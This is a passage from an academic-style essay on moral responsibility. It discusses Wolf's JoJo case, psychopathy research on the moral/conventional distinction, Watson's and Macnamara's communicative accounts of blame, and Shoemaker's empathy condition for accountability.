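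Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, suspect that even JoJo was able to know better. Their students needed a lot of coaching before they would excuse him, because they found it hard to believe he couldn't see that torture was wrong. So Faraci and Shoemaker surveyed 90 students at Bowling Green State University, giving each one of three versions of the story. The plainest version described a sadistic dictator without mentioning his childhood. Another added the childhood Wolf described, in a country cut off from the outside world. In the last version, JoJo also spent a year abroad at 21 and saw leaders who treated their subjects with respect.

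The students rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. The average was 5.8 for the dictator whose childhood was left out of the story, 4.77 for the JoJo of Wolf's story and 4.93 for the JoJo who had been abroad. The childhood lowered the blame, but no student thought it removed all blame. The year abroad made no significant difference, which surprised Faraci and Shoemaker, although they admit their sample may have been too small to detect one.

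The students' answers make it hard to treat JoJo's innocence as obvious, but they don't show that it is fair to blame someone who could not have known better. The students were not told that JoJo was unable to learn, so those who blamed him may have assumed that he could have known better.

### Not knowing and not being able to know

Faraci and Shoemaker mainly object that Wolf moves too quickly from what JoJo does not know to what he cannot know. They grant that his ignorance is unusual. Most people who wrong someone through moral ignorance fail to realise that a particular act shows ill will, and they apologise once they find out. JoJo knows that he is showing ill will to his prisoners but does not know that there is anything wrong with it. Ignorance this deep may be very hard to cure, but it does not follow that it is incurable.

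Some philosophers think that ignorance of right and wrong can excuse people even if they were able to learn the difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets out their reasoning. A pilot who starts her take-off without realising that a lock is still holding the plane's controls is to blame only if she is to blame for not realising it. Gideon Rosen argues that the same is true of moral ignorance. On this view, the German policemen who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942 would be blameworthy if they knew it was wrong, or if they were to blame for not knowing.

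Whether or not that conclusion is right, such ignorance can at most excuse the policemen. It doesn't show that they were exempt. Suppose that JoJo loses power, goes into exile and meets the mother of a man he had killed. If over the years he comes to see what he did to her, then he was always someone from whom others could demand regard, however poor his chances of learning it at home. If nothing anyone tells him ever makes her grief seem relevant, he is more plausibly exempt.

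### What moral competence might mean

It is also unclear what JoJo would have to learn. Suppose a care assistant is alone with an elderly resident who has fallen asleep with her purse open. The assistant may know that people call taking the money theft, and that they condemn theft. She could know this as a local custom, the way a tourist knows which hand to eat with.

She may also understand why taking the money is wrong. If so, she sees that it belongs to the resident, who trusts her and would be frightened to find it gone. She thinks these facts count against stealing it, and would still count if nobody disapproved.

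Finally, this understanding may move her to leave the purse alone. People often understand why an act is wrong without being moved enough to refrain. They can also know what others condemn without understanding why, as children do when they learn that a word is rude before they learn what it means.

Requiring that moral reasons actually move a responsible agent would excuse every deliberate wrongdoer, much as requiring strong reasons-responsiveness would. A more sensible requirement is that the agent can be moved by moral reasons, as Wallace holds when he includes the power to act on them.

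At the other extreme, some writers think that knowing the rules is enough for at least some responsibility. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports the suggestion that people with psychopathy may fail to grasp what is distinctively bad about causing distress, but still know which acts the law forbids. Someone who knows only that people condemn theft can still choose not to steal, if only to stay out of trouble, so he can hardly complain that he had no way to avoid a fine.

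People who resent a thief demand that he behave himself and that he have some regard for the person he robbed. If he can't see why her loss matters, regard for her can't be his reason for not stealing. So if he knows only what people condemn, it may be fair to fine him but not to resent him. Wolf also seems to have understanding in mind when she talks about appreciating the world for what it is.

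### Can someone show contempt without knowing it is wrong?

Levy and Shoemaker argue that JoJo may not have disrespected his victims if he could not comprehend the norms he broke. Their argument concerns what he did to his victims, whereas an argument from fairness concerns what blame does to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKenna similarly thinks that a person with a severe enough moral impairment cannot act from the relevant kind of good or ill will.

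Levy compares a person with psychopathy to an anthropologist living in a community whose moral rules she can recite but does not accept. She follows the rules only because her hosts care about them. Levy thinks a person with psychopathy may be in much the same position everywhere, except that he has no moral qualms about upsetting the people around him.

Suppose this man lives in a slave-owning society and doesn't help his neighbours hunt for an escaped slave. He breaks a rule they take to be moral, but he plainly does not deserve their condemnation. Levy argues that the situation looks the same to the man when he breaks a genuine moral rule, such as the one against assault. In both cases he ignores a rule that has no authority for him.

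Levy concludes that the man's assault has little of the moral content that would justify full blame. He uses "content" to mean what the agent intends and the facts the agent is aware of and considers potentially relevant. Following Nomy Arpaly, he holds that an act has the most moral content when the agent responds to moral reasons, less when the agent knows of such reasons but disregards them, and the least when the agent does not register them at all.

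Levy also argues that killing someone cuts off their plans and projects, and that a killer can intend this harm only if he understands what it is to have them. He cites evidence that some people with psychopathy find it hard to imagine their own past and future from the inside. One prisoner told interviewers that he meant to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, although he was not qualified for any of these jobs.

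This seems too weak to support the conclusion. Someone who plans badly can still know that other people have plans. A swindler who promises a couple a comfortable retirement, for example, is relying on their plans. Levy accepts that some people with psychopathy plan well, and he limits this part of his argument to those who don't.

### The attributionist reply

Attributionists reject both the argument from fairness and the argument about disrespect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert think responsibility depends on whether an act reflects the wrongdoer's own judgement about what counts as a reason. They do not require that he had a decent upbringing or could have recognised that his act was wrong. JoJo knows that his prisoners are in agony, and he judges that this is no reason to spare them. A prisoner who learns that JoJo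 never had much chance to think otherwise may understand him better, but this does not make JoJo's contempt for the prisoner any less real.

An attributionist can also explain why the two cases in Levy's comparison differ, even if they look the same to the man himself. His neighbours may be wrong to condemn him for staying at home during the hunt, because he is ignoring a rule that nobody should have. But when he assaults someone, he ignores that person's pain, so his victim has good reason to object.

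Levy would reply that the man does not ignore the pain as a moral reason, because he has never seen it as one. This reply assumes that contempt always involves recognising someone's claim and brushing it aside, but a slaveholder who sincerely believes that slaves have no claims on him seems clearly to show contempt. A shark shows no contempt for a swimmer. So contempt seems to require at least that the agent can judge whose interests matter, even if he judges badly. JoJo meets this condition. It is harder to say whether someone meets it if the question of whose interests matter has never meant anything to him.

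Critics including Levy, Wallace and Watson object that attributionists turn blame into something like a bad grade. A teacher can think an essay is dreadful without holding anything against the student. If blaming JoJo meant only judging that he has terrible values, it would leave out the demand that he treat people better and the resentment felt by those he tortured.

Contempt is an attitude towards someone, so the comparison with a grade is not quite fair. Because the prisoner is the object of JoJo's contempt, he has a complaint that a teacher doesn't have about a weak essay. Some attributionists also describe blame as a protest, which can be legitimate even if the wrongdoer could not have known better. But protesting what JoJo did is not obviously the same as making a demand he could have met.

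Part of the disagreement is about what people think when they resent someone. Jada Twedt Strabbing, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, takes resentment to include the thought that the wrongdoer could have acted with a better quality of will. If she is right, and JoJo could not have seen that he was doing wrong, it is a mistake to resent him. If resentment involves only the thought that he showed ill will, then resentment fits him. The encyclopedia also suggests that there may be two kinds of resentment, and that only the simpler one fits people like him.

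Watson's later view similarly allows that someone with a serious moral impairment can do wrongs that matter for blame without being accountable for them. This seems right about JoJo if he is unable to learn. His cruelty is attributable to him, and his victims have good reason to hate it, but it makes little sense to demand regard from someone who could never understand why he should give it.

### Moral and conventional rules

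Psychopathy is a useful test case in the debate about moral competence. It is a personality disorder whose typical features include callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy. People who have it can be intelligent and know what the law forbids, so any problem with their moral understanding is not just part of a general confusion. Watson discussed the murderer Robert Harris for similar reasons.

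Much of the research uses a task that psychologists first gave to children. The researcher describes someone breaking a rule and asks what is wrong with it. TEDS's *Scoring Moral-Conventional Task*, a scoring sheet from a British study of twins, lists questions about what a boy does at school. Participants say whether what he does is okay, how bad it is from 1 to 10, and why. They then say whether it would be okay if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. Participants who explain that hitting is bad "because it hurts" score a point for mentioning the victim's welfare, but they score nothing for saying that it is against the rules.

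Children as young as three can usually distinguish what psychologists call moral rules from conventional rules, which depend on someone's authority. They say that it is fine to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but that it is not fine to pull someone's hair even if the teacher allows it.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair published an influential study of how people with psychopathy do on this task. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes his participants as patients in psychiatric hospitals with the legal classification "Psychopathic Disorder". Levy reports that they did not reliably distinguish moral from conventional rules, but notes that the sample was small. Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy, since a rule against causing suffering may seem like any other rule to someone who is not affected by other people's suffering.

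The patients said that breaking conventional rules was wrong regardless of what anyone allowed. If they thought that moral rules were just conventions, they should have said that hitting was fine whenever someone in authority allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed so that they would get out sooner, but perhaps they really did think that all rules were moral. Either explanation makes the study weak evidence that they saw morality as mere convention.

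Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, tried to remove the incentive to look good. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and healthy people who were not in prison. According to Levy, they told the participants that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules and asked them to identify those acts, so calling everything wrong was no longer an option. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed, but IQ and some individual features of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

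Levy objects that the change in design also changed the question. Blair asked participants what they themselves thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni and his colleagues, on Levy's reading, asked what most people would think. An intelligent prisoner could answer this from knowing how people talk, just as the anthropologist could. Knowing that exactly half of the acts belonged in each group also helped. Levy notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, and that prisoners with more of the emotional features of psychopathy did worse. His objection explains how the prisoners could have done well without moral understanding, but it does not show that they lacked it.

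### What the scores show

The task is a rough measure of moral understanding. Levy points out that boxers can waive the rule against punching, although it is clearly a moral rule. Pinching someone causes pain, but it is probably less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour. Someone who believes that acts are wrong because God forbids them makes morality depend on authority, but is not blind to morality. The table shows how much one could learn from a score if the person answered honestly.

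| What moral competence might mean | If the score is normal | If the score is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which acts people call wrong | The person very probably knows this | The person may not know this, or may have an unusual view of which rules depend on authority |
| Understanding why those acts are wrong | The person may understand, or may have learned the pattern from how others talk | The person may not understand why harm matters, but may understand other parts of morality |
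| Being moved by that understanding | The score says almost nothing, because giving the right answer costs nothing | The score says almost nothing, because people can care about someone without classifying rules correctly |

Asking why an act is wrong is the most useful way to find out whether someone understands. A participant who says "It hurts her" has at least picked out the right fact. But he could have learned to say this too, so it would be better to ask about unfamiliar harms that have no standard answer. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* raises a related problem with studies that use standard moral dilemmas, which test abstract principles and so may miss a difficulty with judging acts that cause distress.

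Other studies measure more directly what people themselves value. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, gave a questionnaire to 222 male offenders. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but no less to loyalty, purity or respect for authority. So even if psychopathy weakens a person's grasp of why harm matters, it may leave other parts of his moral outlook largely intact.

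*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that asked some American adults whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in what they think society condemns and in what they accept themselves. This counts against the view that they know everything others know and merely don't care, though the participants were online workers, not patients or prisoners.

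Researchers have taken the mixed findings to show a puzzling gap between normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour, as Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note. The gap is less puzzling if the knowledge is only of what people condemn, since there is no reason to expect such knowledge to make anyone care. But the same behaviour could come from someone who understands why harm is wrong and doesn't care. Attributionists could blame both people, whereas Wolf's argument might exempt the one who cannot understand but gives no reason to exempt the one who understands and doesn't care.

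There may be no sharp line between two such men. Levy allows that psychopathy, or the abilities it impairs, may come in degrees, and he thinks the blame people deserve should vary accordingly.

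## The ability to understand and answer criticism

Someone could understand why harm matters and still be very bad at understanding and answering criticism. A doctor might care about his patients and be able to explain why it is bad to frighten or hurt them. When one patient tells him angrily that he had no right to change her tablets without asking her, he sees that she is upset, so he lowers his voice and offers her a glass of water, but it doesn't occur to him that she has said something he ought to answer.

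Several philosophers think that blame is a kind of message, and that an agent who could never understand it would therefore not be a fit target of blame.

### Watson's argument

The argument comes from Watson's 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*, which looks for the reason behind Strawson's exemptions. Holton's lecture notes on the essay, *Free Will XI*, explain why the exemptions need a reason. A child or a person with psychopathy can show plenty of ill will. Strawson explains responsibility by the practice of holding people responsible, so he can't simply reply that they are not responsible.

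Watson suggested that resentment is partly a way of addressing someone. We can set out his argument in four steps:

1. Resentment and the other blaming attitudes are at least the beginnings of communication. Their most direct expression is a complaint to the wrongdoer and a demand for reasonable regard.
2. It makes sense to address a demand to someone only if she can understand it.
3. The demand in blame is a moral one, so she needs some moral understanding to understand it.
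4. So blame loses its point when its target lacks moral understanding, which is why such people are exempt.

Watson does not use "point" to mean usefulness. Wang, in *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge*, quotes a passage in which Watson accepts that expressing resentment towards a child often has good effects. Parents who shout at a toddler for drawing on the wall may well stop her from doing it again. But if she doesn't understand what they are demanding, the shouting deters her much as a loud noise deters a cat from jumping on the table.

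The second premise also doesn't require the demand to succeed. It makes sense to ask a stranger to move his van even if he will refuse.

Wallace requires more than understanding. He describes moral relationships as defined by "the successful exchange of moral criticism and justification" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and concludes that it is reasonable to hold someone accountable only if she is at least a candidate for this exchange. A child who understands a scolding, but can't yet explain why she did something or object that her brother made the mess, might meet Watson's requirement but not Wallace's. An adult who sulks whenever anyone corrects him meets both, because a candidate need not be good at the exchange.

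### A quarrel in three stages

McKenna has developed the idea furthest. He thinks that holding someone responsible is like replying in a conversation that the wrongdoer started by acting as he did. The encyclopedia lists the stages as a moral contribution, a moral address and a moral account, after which the exchange may continue.

Hugh and Carla teach at the same school. Carla has told him in confidence that she is applying for a job elsewhere. When the head teacher is deciding which of them will run a new course, Hugh mentions Carla's plans, and the head gives him the course.

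Hugh's remark is the moral contribution. To make one, he must be able to act with regard or disregard for Carla. If her four-year-old son had blurted out the same news, she would be just as badly off, but she would have no slight to take up with him.

Carla's moral address comes the next morning, when she tells Hugh, "I told you that in confidence, and you used it to get the course." Hugh has to understand that the accusation is about her trust in him, not just about news reaching the wrong person. He also has to realise that she is accusing him and waiting for a reply. If he concluded only that she was in a bad mood and best avoided, he would be treating her as the doctor treated his patient.

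His reply is the moral account. He might apologise, or offer the excuse that he thought the head already knew. He might instead try to justify himself by saying that the head asked him directly and he wasn't prepared to lie, or deny that he ever wanted the course. To do any of this honestly, he has to know why he spoke up and compare that with what Carla says about him. If he tells her that he was thinking of the pupils when he was really thinking of the course, he hasn't answered her question.

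Carla might then forgive Hugh, or she might say, "You could have told her to ask me." If she says this, Hugh has to see that it is a good objection to his excuse or explain why it isn't. Repeating the excuse wouldn't answer her. An agent that could give a suitable reply to each accusation, but couldn't deal with the response to that reply, could manage only the first exchange in a quarrel.

### Having a claim on someone

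The American philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that understanding a demand also involves recognising another person's authority to make it. Hugh might apologise to Carla because she looks miserable and an apology would cheer her up. Anyone else might have the same reason to cheer her up, and could do so in another way, such as by bringing her chocolates. Or Hugh might apologise because he owed her his silence and now owes her an admission. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, one that depends on her being entitled to demand something of him in particular.

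In *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, Macnamara gives the example of a mother who tells her children to clean their rooms. Their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms herself. The rooms are clean, but the mother has not got what she asked for, since she wanted the children to clean them because she told them to.

According to Wang, Darwall requires a responsible agent to be able to take moral demands as conclusive reasons for acting and to hold himself responsible, which means making the same demand of himself that others make of him. Hugh would lack this second ability if he kept secrets only when someone was there to insist on it.

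The example of the doctor shows why one might want such a requirement. He looks after his patients well most of the time, but a patient can't stop him by saying that the decision is hers. She would have to persuade him that asking her first was better for her health. She would then be managing him, which is close to taking the objective stance.

It is less obvious that she could never resent him. If he grew careless and gave her the wrong tablets, his lack of concern would still show something about him. Darwall's requirement is therefore more convincing for accountability than for attributability.

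### Asking for recognition

Macnamara doubts that blame is a demand. It would be odd for Carla to demand on Tuesday that Hugh keep a secret he gave away on Monday. The idea fits praise even worse, since a man who thanks his neighbour for clearing the snow from his path is hardly demanding anything. Telech (2021) notes in *Praise as Moral Address* that most philosophers who treat the reactive attitudes as forms of address take them to be demands. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks praise is an invitation to accept credit for an act and to join the person giving the praise in valuing it.

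Macnamara holds that when we praise or blame someone, we recognise the moral significance of what she did and call on her to recognise it too. If the act was wrong, she does this by sincerely acknowledging her fault, typically by feeling guilty, apologising and making amends.

Macnamara uses this to give a version of Watson's argument that doesn't depend on whether blame is a demand. She starts from the idea that a responsible agent is someone who can fill the role of the person blamed. People can fill a role only if they can do what it involves. A groom, for example, must be able to make a promise, and a teacher to convey information. Blame is meant to get the person blamed to acknowledge a fault, so filling that role requires the ability to do so sincerely, which in turn requires appreciating why it was a fault.

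The response that Macnamara thinks blame seeks is right for someone who is guilty. But if Carla is wrong, and the head already knew about her plans, Hugh should say so. A man who felt guilty at every reproach, deserved or not, would give the response Macnamara describes, but Carla would learn nothing from his apology. Macnamara could reply that sincerely acknowledging a fault requires judging that one committed it, and that anyone who can make this judgment can also judge that he didn't. But it seems better to make this ability explicit, as Wallace does by including justification in the exchange.

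### Answerable without an answer

Carla's complaint contains a request for reasons. Philosophers disagree about when such a request makes sense, and hence about what people are answerable for. *Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs 2013) begins with a puppy that destroys a couch. Its owner may be angry with it and train it to leave the furniture alone, but she can't sensibly demand that it justify itself, as she could if a friend had destroyed the couch.

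Angela Smith extends this to attitudes that people never chose. She thinks many of our fears, desires and feelings of contempt reflect judgements about what matters, so others can ask us to justify them as if we had stated those judgements aloud. Hieronymi holds a similar view. If a man's contempt for a colleague shows only in how often he interrupts her, she can still ask him what he has against her. On this view all moral responsibility rests on answerability, so an attitude can count for or against someone only if others can ask for her reasons for it.

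Shoemaker argues that some attitudes are attributable to a person who can't justify them. In one of his examples, the mother of a serial killer judges her son worthless but still cares about him. In another, a woman still cares about an abusive former boyfriend although she doesn't believe he deserves it. Shoemaker thinks these attachments are attributable to the two women and reveal something important about them. But the attachments don't rest on reasons, so neither woman could justify hers, and demanding that she do so would be pointless. His argument has the same form as Watson's. He says that a demand for justification is a form of communication and makes sense only if its target has the capacity to respond to it.

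Smith replies that such attitudes are more closely connected to judgement than they seem. She would say that the mother, at some level, sees something that justifies her caring about her son. Smith and Shoemaker also disagree about a man who is afraid of spiders although he knows they are harmless. Smith thinks his fear implies that spiders are dangerous, which contradicts what he believes, so others can fairly call him irrational. Shoemaker replies that the man can't justify being in this state either, so asking him to is just as pointless.

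Hubbs defends Smith with an idea from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A person who is asked "Why are you doing that?" may reject the question because she didn't know she was doing it, or she may accept it and say that she has no reason. In the second case the question is legitimate even though it has no answer. Hubbs describes a man who knows that nothing supports his racist attitudes but still treats people insultingly because of them. It makes sense to ask him to justify this, even though he can't, and "I have no good reason" would be a damning reply.

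Hubbs is convincing about the racist, because admitting that he has no reason is admitting a fault. It is less clear what the killer's mother would be admitting, since few people would think she has done anything wrong. But even if Shoemaker is right about her, she is not exempt. She can talk about her feelings for her son, say why she wishes she could give him up, and answer for nearly everything else she does. Unlike the puppy, she can treat a request for reasons as a request for reasons, and someone can have that ability but be unable to answer a particular question.

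### Resentment kept to oneself

Carla might resent Hugh for years and never mention it. Scanlon objects that her unspoken blame is not communication, even if telling Hugh about it would be. Brink and Nelkin (2024) also think communicative theories cannot easily account for private blame. Watson had called the reactive attitudes only "incipient" forms of communication, but Macnamara thinks this is a weak reply unless someone explains what "incipient" means.

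Her own explanation distinguishes a message from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while still in the owner's garage. It represents people as staying off his land, and its function is to get them to do so. She uses "function" in the biological sense, in which hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped blood and this helps explain why hearts exist now.

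Macnamara argues that resentment has a function of this kind. It represents someone as having done wrong, and it shows in people's faces. She thinks wrongdoers have responded to it often enough by feeling guilty and making amends, and that this has held communities together. People who grow up in such communities come to care about morality and so feel resentment when someone flouts it. Resentment therefore exists today partly because it led wrongdoers to acknowledge fault in the past, and prompting such acknowledgement is still its function even when Carla hides her resentment.

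There is little evidence that resentful faces make people feel guilty. Psychologists have linked at least six basic emotions to characteristic facial expressions, and have found that people respond to some of these with emotions of their own. But Macnamara admits that she has no specific evidence that resentment elicits guilt in this way, and she relies partly on everyday experience. She does cite a finding that angry faces elicit fear. If resentment is a kind of anger, it may often have controlled people's behavior by frightening them, which doesn't require them to have any moral understanding.

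McKenna deals with silence differently. His central case, according to Botting's *A dialectical model of moral address* (2016), is blame expressed openly to a wrongdoer who is present, and he thinks that what holds for this case holds for others to the extent that they resemble it. *What's the Point of Blame* (2017) similarly recommends starting from the simplest form of blame, which may help to explain the others. This approach makes sense of Carla's silence, since what she feels is what she would say to Hugh if she spoke. But a rehearsal resembles a performance without needing an audience, so one would still have to show that silent blame, like spoken blame, requires someone who could understand it.

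### More than one point

Wang also asks what it means to say that blame has a point. One answer is that people who blame intend to communicate, but those who hide their resentment usually intend not to. Wang then imagines Matt, whose therapist has told him that practising anger will relieve his stress. The next day he blames a friend for breaking a promise, mainly for his own health. It would be strange if Matt's intentions decided whether his friend was a responsible agent.

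It might instead mean that blame is appropriate only towards people who can respond to it. But this is more or less what the argument was supposed to prove. Wang therefore thinks Watson's defenders should talk about the function of blame, as Macnamara does.

But blame has several functions. For instance, it shows onlookers which norms the blamer is committed to and that she is good at noticing when someone breaks them. Hugh could recognize this signal even if he couldn't feel guilt. Macnamara accepts that resentment has more than one function, so she needs to explain why the one that requires moral understanding should determine who is exempt.

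Wang considers requiring that blame fit all its functions, but he finds this hard to motivate. A model in a fashion show can wear a ring as decoration without anyone complaining that she isn't married. He thinks the best repair is to let the requirement depend on the function that blame serves in a given context. This would narrow Watson's conclusion. Whether Hugh can understand Carla matters when she wants him to own up, but it may not matter when she complains about him to a friend so that the friend won't confide in him.

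### The dead and the unreachable

One objection to the view that blame seeks a response is that people blame the dead, who can't give one. Macnamara replies that such blame accurately represents what the dead person did while she was a responsible agent, but goes wrong in seeking a response that she can no longer give. Smith thinks that when people today blame American slaveholders, they want the living to keep acknowledging how terrible the slaveholders' wrongs were.

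Both replies are plausible, but if blaming a dead slaveholder is accurate because of the capacities he had when he was alive, Macnamara has to concede that blame can be deserved without anyone being there to receive it. A defender of Watson could say that the slaveholder must at least have been able to understand his victims' complaints when he wronged them. This condition fits what people think about the dead and still exempts infants. People who are merely absent are an easier case, because they could understand criticism sent in a letter.

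Matthew Talbert raises a harder case, in which prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp condemned the men who were murdering them. He thinks their demands had a point even if the executioners were too hardened to be moved. One of the executioners might have had a change of heart at the last moment, but Talbert finds it strange to suppose that blaming them was appropriate because of this remote possibility. He concludes that it can also be appropriate to blame people who are incapable of responding.

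In a 2011 essay, Watson replied that someone who will not listen is different in kind from someone who cannot. Nazis, mafiosi and white supremacists occasionally return to morality, and Watson says "return" because such people already care about some values and some individuals. He supposes that people with psychopathy have no such concerns to return to.

Macnamara explains why this matters with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that something is wrong with promising a donkey a carrot, even if one means to hand it over. A donkey isn't the sort of creature one can make a promise to. Similarly, she thinks, blaming someone who can't acknowledge a fault puts him in a role he can't fill, and his failure to reply is only a result of this. The executioners could fill the role, though they refused to.

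This answers Talbert's argument as he stated it, because he reasoned from cases in which blame gets no response to cases in which it couldn't get one. But he could still ask why the person blamed needs to be able to respond. Macnamara concedes that a full defence would need a theory of what makes someone eligible for a role, and she doesn't yet have one.

*Addressed Blame and Hostility* (De Mesel, 2020) discusses another puzzle, taken from Benjamin Bagley, about people who can respond to criticism. If an offender would come to appreciate the demand by thinking clearly about what he already cares about, he has made a mistake in his thinking, and hostility seems unnecessary. If he wouldn't, addressing him is futile. But Hugh might be able to see that he treated Carla badly and be in no hurry to think about it. Her anger makes that harder to put off than a polite note would. So the ability to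 understand criticism may depend partly on how the critic expresses it, and someone's indifference to a mild remark is poor evidence that he lacks the ability.

### Robert Harris

Watson tested his argument on Robert Alton Harris, a California murderer who had suffered terribly as a child. Harris seemed beyond the reach of moral dialogue, but he was also an obvious target of blame. If the worst people are those whom no moral appeal can move, Watson's argument seems to exempt them from blame because they are so bad.

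The best reply comes from Watson's later discussion of people who will not listen. If Harris once felt the force of other people's claims and turned against them, he understood what he was rejecting, and his refusal to listen was itself something to resent. If he never understood those claims, he was like a JoJo who could not learn, and was not accountable. It may be impossible to tell from the outside which is true, and that uncertainty might explain some of the unease people feel about him.

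Holton raises a second difficulty. Learning about Harris's childhood usually changes how people feel about him. But whether someone can understand a moral demand depends on what he is like now, so it is hard to see why his past should matter. Watson rejects the answer that Harris's childhood shows he had no choice, because people still blame him after hearing about it, and because they think "No wonder!" rather than "It had to be!"

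In another paper, Agule argues that blame and sympathy are both fitting responses to such wrongdoers, and that the two conflict. He thinks these cases raise questions about whether and how people should blame, but reveal little about what responsibility is. If he is right, that helps Watson, because Harris's past could make people hesitate over how to treat him without bearing on whether he was able to answer their criticism.

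### Protest

Talbert has another explanation of why the prisoners' condemnation served a purpose. Following the philosopher Bernard Boxill, he says that people sometimes blame a wrongdoer to change him, and sometimes simply to affirm their own moral standing. A woman whose employer has cheated her might tell him so on her last day, with no one else in the office, although she knows he will shrug. By telling him, she refuses to accept that people may treat her like that.

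Smith also describes blame as protest, but she thinks it always seeks a moral reply, either from the wrongdoer or from other people. Her version explains why protests are so often public. It also means blame can have a point even when the wrongdoer cannot reply.

Macnamara answers Talbert by separating a person's aim from the function of what she uses. A man can use a stapler to prop a door open, but its function is still to fasten paper. Similarly, the woman may want only to assert herself, but her resentment still has the function of getting her employer to admit his fault. Macnamara also says that people don't decide to feel resentment as a means to some end. In reply to Smith, she compares resentment to an open letter, which everyone can read but which still has an addressee. She thinks blame is a way of holding someone responsible, and that holding someone responsible is always something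 one person does to another.

The stapler comparison shows that protest and address are compatible, but it doesn't show that protest would be out of place if the employer couldn't understand it. The woman would still be right about how he had treated her, and her colleagues could still hear her protest. So Talbert and Smith may be right that some blame doesn't need a target who can answer. But someone who can't answer isn't taking part when others blame him. They are protesting about him, as they might after he had left the room. The ability to answer criticism is therefore easier to defend as a condition of taking part in holding one another responsible than as a condition of being open to every kind of blame.

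### The abilities involved

The quarrel between Hugh and Carla calls for at least five abilities, and an agent could have some of them without the others.

- Understanding the charge. Hugh must see that Carla is accusing him of betraying her trust. If he knew only that he had broken a rule about private conversations, he would have missed most of what she said.
- Seeing the charge as addressed to oneself. The doctor understood every word his patient said but treated her anger as a symptom. Someone might also agree warmly that people shouldn't betray confidences and not realise that he is the one who has to reply.
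- Giving one's real reasons. Hugh must be able to say what actually led him to speak. A liar has this ability and chooses not to use it. A man who sincerely offers whatever explanation sounds best doesn't have it, however reasonable he seems.
- Judging whether the charge is sound. Hugh must compare the accusation with what he did and why, and change his mind if Carla makes a good point. Someone who apologises for everything fails here, as does someone who never finds that he was at fault.
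- Acknowledging the charge or rebutting it. Hugh must act on his judgement by admitting the wrong and trying to put it right, or by defending himself. He may not need words for this, since a man who has lost his speech can still return what he took. Macnamara thinks that a sincere admission also requires the capacity to feel guilt.

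## Emotion, concern for others and consciousness

If Macnamara is right that a sincere admission requires the capacity for guilt, an agent that feels nothing can't sincerely admit a fault. Suppose Hugh understood Carla's complaint, judged it sound and gave up the course without feeling any discomfort. Carla might feel that he still hadn't apologised. But it is hard to say whether she would want the feeling itself or something that feelings usually indicate, such as concern for her.

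Philosophers have proposed emotional requirements ranging from empathy with the person one has hurt to simply being able to feel pleasure and pain. The main test cases have been autistic people and companies, because both seem able to answer for what they do and each has led someone to doubt one of the requirements.

### Shoemaker's empathy condition

In a 2007 article, *Moral Address, Moral Responsibility, and the Boundaries of the Moral Community*, Shoemaker argued that an accountable agent must be open to being moved by other people's claims, which takes what he calls identifying empathy. Suppose a student plays loud music at two in the morning, and the old man downstairs knocks to say that he can't sleep. She may know that tenants shouldn't keep one another awake, but Shoemaker thinks she must also be able to see the noise from the old man's side and turn it down because she cares about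 him.

Shoemaker adjusted the condition to include people whom a simpler version would have excluded. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may find it hard to imagine how his behaviour affects someone who isn't there, but respond at once when a person in front of him is upset. Shoemaker therefore allowed the agent to empathise with either the person harmed or the person complaining. An autistic woman may not see from a friend's face that he is hurt, but may find out by asking him or working it out, so Shoemaker also allowed any method of reaching the other person's point of view.

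In his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, David Shoemaker tied accountability to regard for others, which includes treating what matters to someone else as a reason and responding emotionally to how she is doing. A person can be better at one of these than the other, so this version of his view makes it easier to say that someone is accountable in some respects and impaired in others.

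The changes make the condition more plausible, but they also make it less clear why empathy is needed. If any way of taking up the old man's point of view will do, perhaps the student could do it without feeling anything. Shoemaker would probably say that without feeling, she would have no reason to take it up. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, quotes him as saying that someone unable to feel would be unable to care, so all her options would be "on an equal footing". Most of the later disputes depend on this claim about what caring is.

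### Reading, sharing and caring

The word "empathy" covers several abilities, and a person can have one without the others. A confidence trickster may understand a widow's loneliness well and use it to steal her savings. A squeamish man who sees a cyclist fall may wince as if he had hit the road himself, then hurry off because he can't bear to look. A father may be devoted to his teenage son but unable to understand the boy's moods.

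The philosopher Elisa Aaltola would say that the trickster has cognitive empathy, the ability to represent another person's state of mind. The squeamish man has affective empathy, since he shares some of what the cyclist feels. Only the father clearly cares about the other person, in the sense that he wants things to go well for his son and will go to some trouble to help.

Caring about someone seems more relevant to accountability than understanding them or sharing their feelings. The widow's complaint is that the trickster didn't care about her, however well he understood her. The cyclist would have the same complaint against the man who left her in the road, even if she learned that he had felt a twinge in his own knee.

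### Conscience and autism

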